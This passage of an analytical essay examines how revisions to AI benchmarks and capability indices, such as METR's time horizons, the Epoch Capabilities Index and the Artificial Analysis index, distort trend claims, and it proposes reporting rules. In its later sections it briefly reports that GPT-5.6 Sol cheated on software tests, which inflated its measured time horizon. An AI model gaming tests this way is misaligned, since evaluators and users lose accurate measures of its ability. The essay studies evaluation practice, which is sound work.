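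Leaving the old values unchanged also links the two series, with an assumed ratio of 1 between them. METR did this for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in its trend since 2019. Rescaling those three models' time horizons by the new-to-old ratio for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would cut them by 35% and shorten the doubling time since 2019 by roughly 5%.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

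If two versions of a test share some tasks, an analyst can compare models on those tasks alone. METR's two suites, for example, have 102 unchanged tasks in common. Using only the shared tasks keeps the definition fixed, provided that they have not leaked into training data, but it discards everything the new tasks were meant to add.

Item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can use the other tasks too. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, so students who sat different exams can be placed on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, treating each whole benchmark as if it were one question. Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They model a score as

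score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's time-horizon curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and 12% on a new one, and model B scores 50% on the new test but never took the old one. If both tests have a slope of 1, A's scores imply that the new test is two units harder than the old one. B's capability equals the new test's difficulty, so B is two units more capable than A and should score 88% on the old test. With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

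The slope shows how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 index points to raise its expected score on WeirdML from 20% to 80%, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in capability can therefore produce very different score gains on two benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations had no score. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because the method depends on overlap. If a group of new models were tested only on new benchmarks, the method could not place them on the same scale as the older models.

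The scale also has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, a language-understanding benchmark, and on their scale GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The current index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's change from 2.65 to 150 is only a change of units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### What happens when new benchmarks enter the index

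The index has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI warns that because every update refits all the data, a model's value may shift slightly even when the model has no new results. For example, if a new benchmark turns out to be harder than it first appeared, the estimates for every model tested on it can change. A trend should use values from a single download of the index, since values from different times come from different fits.

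New benchmarks are also the hardest to place. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little information about how hard the test is, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Higher scores from later models should correct this.

The choice of benchmarks had a moderate effect on the trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their index. When they refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that losing a few benchmarks would change the trend only moderately, but leaving out benchmarks at random cannot correct a bias that most of them share.

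One such bias could come from describing each model with a single number. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in images. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude models' index values even if the models stayed the same. The method also assumes that a benchmark's difficulty is constant. If its answers leak, the benchmark becomes easier for newer models, and the index may count their higher scores as progress.

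Epoch's index includes the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. Because 40% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors, Epoch rescales the old scores so that 60% becomes the maximum. GPT-5.5's old score of 35.4% would become 59%, still below the 72.5% reported for it on the corrected problems, although both scores have wide margins of error. If a model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the newer one. This avoids counting similar problems twice, but the index then links the two versions only through other benchmarks, rather than by directly comparing the scores of models tested on both.

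### Two versions of the Artificial Analysis index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on several tests. The method includes no estimate of how hard each test is, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers the average.

Version 4.0 did this on purpose. VentureBeat reported that the new version made the scale harder to climb because leading models had become difficult to tell apart. Three models have scores under both versions. The older scores come from Aigazine, and the newer ones from The Decoder:

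| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | −23 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | −25 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 | 70% |

Gemini 3 Pro was three points ahead of Opus 4.5 under version 3.0 and one point behind it under version 4.0. The three ratios are similar enough to convert old scores roughly. A version 3.0 score of 60 would become 39 to 42, depending on which model's ratio is used. This conversion is precise enough to show that a large drop came from the revision, but not to rank models that are one point apart. All three models were near the top of the index, so they give no evidence about how the revision affected weak models.

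By 31 May 2026, the best score under version 4.0 had risen from 50 to 61, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). Someone comparing that 61 with the earlier 73 would see a fall of 12 points, even though the best score under version 4.0 had risen by 11.

The index has kept changing since then. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to agents' work. In August, a minor update replaced some of the AI models that grade answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same. Another version followed in September. Aigazine lists nine of the tests in version 3.0. Only two of them, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, remain in version 5.0.1, both in revised form.

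Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a different policy from Epoch's on updating old results. One part of the index, AA-Briefcase, uses a chess-style rating based partly on comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model enters the index. This keeps the published total stable, but the ratings of models that entered at different times may rest on different sets of comparisons. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, and a difference of 200 rating points changes the index by 1.5 points. As Raschka points out, the displayed rating can later differ from the frozen one, so the published parts of a score may not add up to the official total.

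Both policies are defensible. Refitting everything gives the best current estimate of the whole history, while freezing lets people cite a number that will not change. A publisher could also do both by refitting the index and archiving each earlier version.

### Does a faster rise mean faster progress?

Even a perfect link between the two series may not be enough to show that progress has accelerated. Showing this requires comparing an earlier gain with a later one on a scale with equal units. On the Celsius scale, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. Some critics argue that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so "faster" may have no fixed meaning.

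Suppose the best model has an index value of 130 one year, 140 the next and 150 the year after. Progress is steady if every 10 points represent the same gain in ability, accelerating if every 10 points represent a doubling of ability, and slowing if each 10 points represent a smaller gain than the last. All three interpretations rank the models in the same order, so the ranking cannot show which is right.

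Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equal units come from the logistic curve in the formula. On that curve, an improvement from 50% to 73% on any one benchmark counts the same as one from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about equally well, but it makes the second improvement only about two-thirds as large as the first. The choice between them could noticeably change the gap between two particular models, but it probably affects the long-run trend much less, because the trend combines many benchmarks of different difficulty.

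More seriously, the method assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape. If old and new benchmarks could have curves of any shape, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate the models of their time. Models trained to reason at length arrived in 2024, along with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. An index that added those tests might rise faster partly because it had begun to measure what the new models did best.

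The time horizon avoids part of this objection because hours are real units, but equal numbers of hours need not be equal amounts of ability. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours and Opus 4.5's is about five. If ability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is a little over one doubling, which sounds more reasonable. But the choice of scale then depends on what sounds reasonable, and a straight line on METR's chart could equally represent steady or exponential growth in ability.

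The objection is much weaker against narrower claims. "The length of task that agents complete half the time doubles every few months" is about human working time on a particular set of tasks, and it can be true or false whatever the right units of ability are. Nguyen and Fithian call this link to an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart, and they note that the ECI lacks it, a tradeoff made to combine many benchmarks. A fall in the doubling time is also meaningful, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of how much faster "intelligence" is growing.

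Agreement between measures can add some support for a reported change in trend. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capabilities grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold acceleration. They compare this with METR's original finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold acceleration. Neither result is strong alone. In simulated data with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues' method detected one 38% of the time on average.

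The agreement would be more convincing if the measures were independent. METR's horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, but they are among the 59 in the current index, so some agreement between the two now follows from how the index is built. Both measures could also have shifted towards reasoning tasks at the same time. The best check would be a measure with different content and a fixed set of tasks, such as WeirdML, but WeirdML has too few early results to settle the question.

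Some claims about speed don't require a scale with equal units. If an open model matches in September the score a closed model reached in March, it is six months behind on that test. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change this lag, because the comparison uses only the order of the scores and the dates. However, both models must have taken the same version of the test.

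## Reporting standards that would prevent misleading trend claims

All of these methods for joining series depend on the publisher disclosing what changed. Several standards already specify what AI developers and evaluators should disclose about a test, but most cover one result at a time, so a developer could follow them closely in two successive years and still publish a misleading trend.

### What existing standards cover

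BetterBench, a framework that Anka Reuel and colleagues published in 2024, rated 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most did not report statistical significance, and outsiders could not easily replicate their results. The practices covered a benchmark's whole life cycle, including maintenance and retirement, but not the claims people made with its scores.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for tests of AI agents, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It covers whether only a capable agent can complete the tasks, whether the grader recognises success, and whether developers report the benchmark's weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service,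 an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because in those tasks the agent was supposed to turn down the request.

Under the checklist, developers should freeze the test environment at release and have a plan for updates. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites. As the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section stopped working, and a leading open agent's score there came out 28 points too low. An agent tested in the first month would have had an advantage over an equally good one tested later, even though nobody had revised the benchmark.

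Repairing a benchmark can also make its old and new scores incomparable. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to fix CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test that had overstated agents' success by about 33 points. The repair made the test better, but an agent scored after it will look much worse than an equally capable agent scored before it. None of the checklist's 13 reporting items covers comparison between versions.

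*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers report tests of chemical and biological risk. For full credit, a developer that runs only part of a test must give the original number of questions and explain how it chose the subset. It must also state which model version it tested and disclose any departure from the scoring that the test's designer recommends. These criteria cover several common sources of drift, but they apply to a single document. Information published elsewhere does not count, so readers don't have to search for it. No criterion covers whether this year's test matches last year's, so a developer could earn full credit in both years while using different subsets.

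*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of another limit. OpenAI's report on o3 gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later scored both models in a harder format that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 got 44% while o1 got 35%. The nine-point gain appeared only when both models were rescored, perhaps because they had reached the ceiling of the easier format. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have declared a departure from it.

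The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released broader draft guidance in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes comparability as one of the draft's design principles. The draft goes further on trends than STREAM because it also includes practices for documenting settings, tracking results over time, quantifying uncertainty and qualifying claims.

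Princeton researchers wanted reporting to cover reliability as well as accuracy. They ran each task five times and compared 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. A trend in accuracy can therefore mislead someone who reads it as a trend in reliability, even if the definition of accuracy never changes.

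*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most explicit guidance on comparison over time. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and its document builds on NIST's draft. It recommends a test protocol that allows comparison "across models, versions, or time points". Scoring should always stay the same, but prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators who refine a protocol should record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results.

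That last requirement is close to what a trend claim needs, but the document does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves problems specific to testing agents to other guidance. Fixed scoring is a good default, but a publisher that discovers a faulty grader has to change it and show how the change affected the series.

### How often publishers disclose enough

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and 96.5% lacked at least one. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. When a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers supplied an average of 0.0% of these settings and outside parties 16.6%.

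Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 fields for each benchmark, and the median benchmark had three of them (10.7%). They attribute such gaps to the public record, but part of this gap probably comes from their database. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card in the source that supplied benchmark descriptions, so a typical benchmark had no card, however good its original paper was. Automated collection can also miss a setting mentioned in a footnote. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how little a reader can find in one place than of how little developers have ever disclosed.

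One of the fields would show whether a benchmark or model is current, deprecated or superseded. It is empty throughout the database, but it is new and voluntary, so we can't yet infer much about developers' willingness to fill it in.

When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling noise. Even so, a series that switches from a developer's scores to an outsider's may show a jump even though the model has not changed.

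Reed and colleagues examined more closely three model reports from spring 2025, all published before STREAM existed. Sixteen of 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report (some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to one another), but individual reports did worse. The best-documented test in each report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports stated concretely what result would have refuted its conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their detail, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

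### Registered outcomes in clinical trials

As a stronger remedy, leading medical journals have since 2005 required researchers to register each clinical trial, including the outcomes they plan to measure, before enrolling patients. This makes it harder to pick the best-looking outcome after seeing the data. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, allows researchers to change an outcome later if they declare and explain the change.

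In a project called COMPare, published in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues tested how well this works. Over six weeks they checked every trial published in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol written before the trial, or in the registry entry if no such protocol was public.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. On average, articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The BMJ* together published all seven. The median delay for the published letters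 was 99 days.

COMPare gives little reason to rely on voluntary endorsement, since all five journals had publicly supported the rule that most of these articles broke. The team could count the discrepancies only because dated plans existed. AI evaluation has few such records, so an outsider who suspects that a company changed its definition often has nothing to compare the new report with.

Unlike a medical trial, an AI series may run for years with no planned end, and nobody in 2025 could have registered the tasks that would still challenge models in 2028. A publisher can instead register a procedure that states how it will treat cheating, which old models it will rescore after a revision, and what kinds of work its tasks should represent. METR wrote that updating its suite had highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. A written definition would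 let outsiders judge whether new tasks belong in the same series.

### Eight rules for a trend claim

Eight rules would let readers separate a change in AI systems from a change in definition:

1. Name the version of the metric next to every figure, including in charts.
2. Publish a dated log of changes to the tasks, grading, software and analysis.
3. Rescore several older systems under the new definition, from weak to strong.
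4. Show the old and new series together.
5. Split the reported change into improvement in the systems and the effect of the revision.
6. Report the success rule, the set-up and any excluded cases, with the range of scores that the exclusions allow.
7. Give an uncertainty range that allows for the choice of tasks.
8. Withhold a headline number when it depends on a disputed rule.

Rule 3 asks for several systems because the result for two depends heavily on which two, as it did in METR's January revision.

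Rule 7 matters because repeated runs can make a score look more certain than it is. Suppose a model always solves the same 60 of 100 questions. Repeating the test gives 60% every time, but a different 100 questions of the same kind would give a different score, with a standard error of about 5 points. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, uses 22 models and three benchmarks to show how to estimate performance beyond the particular questions in a test.

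Revising a benchmark makes comparisons between models less certain. Suppose an older model solves 40 of 100 questions and a newer one solves the same 40 plus 20 more. The gap is 20 points with a standard error of 4, because both models were tested on the same questions. If each model had been tested on a different sample of 100, the standard error would be about 7. Keeping some tasks in common, or rescoring the older model on the new version, recovers much of the lost precision.

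To apply rule 8, a publisher could check whether another defensible method gives a result outside the published uncertainty range. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon fails this check because discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, above the 40-hour upper limit of METR's usual estimate. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon passes because the alternative analyses all gave results within its range, so METR could reasonably publish one estimate.

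An evaluator can publish its data without endorsing a headline number, as METR did when it published all three results for GPT-5.6 Sol and endorsed none of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* and Transformer both led with the cheating and reported the spread of results, so their readers were not left with one misleading figure.

### The rules applied to four cases

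| Case | What the publisher did | Rule that would have changed the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| METR's version 1.1 | Met rules 1, 3, 4 and 7 and most of rule 2 | Rule 5: the revision explains only about a quarter of the contrast between the long-run trend and the newest one |
| OpenAI's SWE-bench subset | Met part of rule 6 by disclosing the 23 missing tasks | The rest of rule 6: GPT-5's possible range of 71.5% to 76.1% includes Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%, so its narrow lead was unproven |
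| California's disengagement reports | Met almost none, though Apple disclosed its own change | Rule 3: applying Apple's new test to its earlier takeovers would have shown how little of its 6,000-fold gain came from better driving |
| OpenAI's unassisted-task rate | Met part of rule 6 and warned that delegation may have changed | Rule 5: success rates by type of work would show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from easier tasks |

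METR did the most to meet these standards. Its 95% range for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Some commentators still attributed too much of the apparent acceleration to the revision, and METR might have prevented this by putting a short calculation next to the new figure. When METR later corrected its curve-fitting error, it also fell short of rule 1, because it changed the time horizons but kept the same version number.

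OpenAI's subset shows why disclosure needs to include how leaving out tasks could affect the results. A reader who learns that 23 tasks are missing still has to work out whether they could reverse the ranking, which OpenAI could have explained in one sentence.

The unassisted-task rate is harder to fix because, under rule 5, a shift in what researchers delegate must also count as a change of definition. OpenAI could calculate October's success rate using March's mix of work, as a price index keeps last year's basket of goods. The result might confirm most of the improvement or very little of it.

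Reporting standards based on past cases will naturally fit those cases. A fairer test would be to apply them to the next few major revisions of definitions and see whether readers still draw the wrong conclusions.

### Objections

METR runs each of its 228 tasks about six times, so rescoring one model takes nearly 1,400 runs. The January revision left 102 of those tasks unchanged. If the testing software had also stayed the same, METR could have reused the old attempts at those tasks and avoided 45% of the runs. A revision that changes only the grading needs no new runs if the evaluator kept the old answers.

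A smaller evaluator could rescore three models on a random sample of tasks and report the wider uncertainty that results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, but a rough estimate of a revision's effect is usually much better than none.

**Retired models.** Evaluators can run the new tasks on a model before its developer withdraws it, as METR did with GPT-4, or include some models with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw. The second option usually leaves out the most capable models, because the best downloadable models are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

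Once old tasks have leaked, a new model's score on them may be too high. Testing old models on new tasks is safer, because those tasks did not exist when the models were trained. Publishers can also keep the tasks private while describing each change in the log. NIST has begun a testing programme that withholds its data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An evaluator that keeps its tasks secret has to be more open about how many it changed and why.

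**Trade secrets.** Most of the rules require only version names, dates, counts and scores. For 16 of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' comparison, at least one company had already published some relevant information, so secrecy cannot explain most of the gaps in the other reports. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share sensitive details with an independent party, which then provides a statement for the public report. OpenAI could publish a success rate for a fixed mix of work without disclosing the mix.

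Requiring publishers to show the old series could keep a discredited measure in use longer. The rules require only one period of overlap, after which the publisher can drop the old definition. CONSORT similarly lets researchers change a poor trial outcome as long as they disclose the change. The editors of *Annals* criticised COMPare as too rigid about original plans, and an AI standard that penalised every revision would deserve the same criticism.

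### Who could enforce the rules

Journals can refuse to publish a trend without figures under both the old and new definitions, but COMPare shows how easily journals endorse a rule and then fail to enforce it. Such a rule would also not cover most of the important claims, which appear in company announcements and on leaderboards.

Independent evaluators are better placed because they hold the task-by-task results, choose when to revise a test and can rescore old models without asking an editor. But they depend on developers for access. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The post was still critical, but an evaluator that needs such approval cannot guarantee that its future posts will be.

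Developers could do the most to prevent misleading trend claims, since only they have internal usage records and withdrawn models. But they also gain the most from a flattering comparison, and in Reuel and colleagues' data they reported fewer settings than outsiders did. Their own promises are therefore a weak basis for enforcement, though customers and evaluators could press them to match their competitors' best practice.

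Regulators can compel disclosure, but they need to follow the rules themselves. California broke rule 4 when it switched from disengagement reports, whereas the US road safety regulator kept its 30-second crash rule partly to protect trend comparisons. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the international network notes, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but a test can have all three and still not be comparable with last year's.

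The most practical arrangement would make each group responsible for what it can control. Evaluators would publish change logs and overlap runs for their own tests. Developers would warn evaluators before withdrawing a model and keep it available for a final round of scoring. Whenever regulators change a definition, they would require reports under both the old and new versions for a few months. They could also make the developers' duties compulsory if voluntary access proved unreliable.
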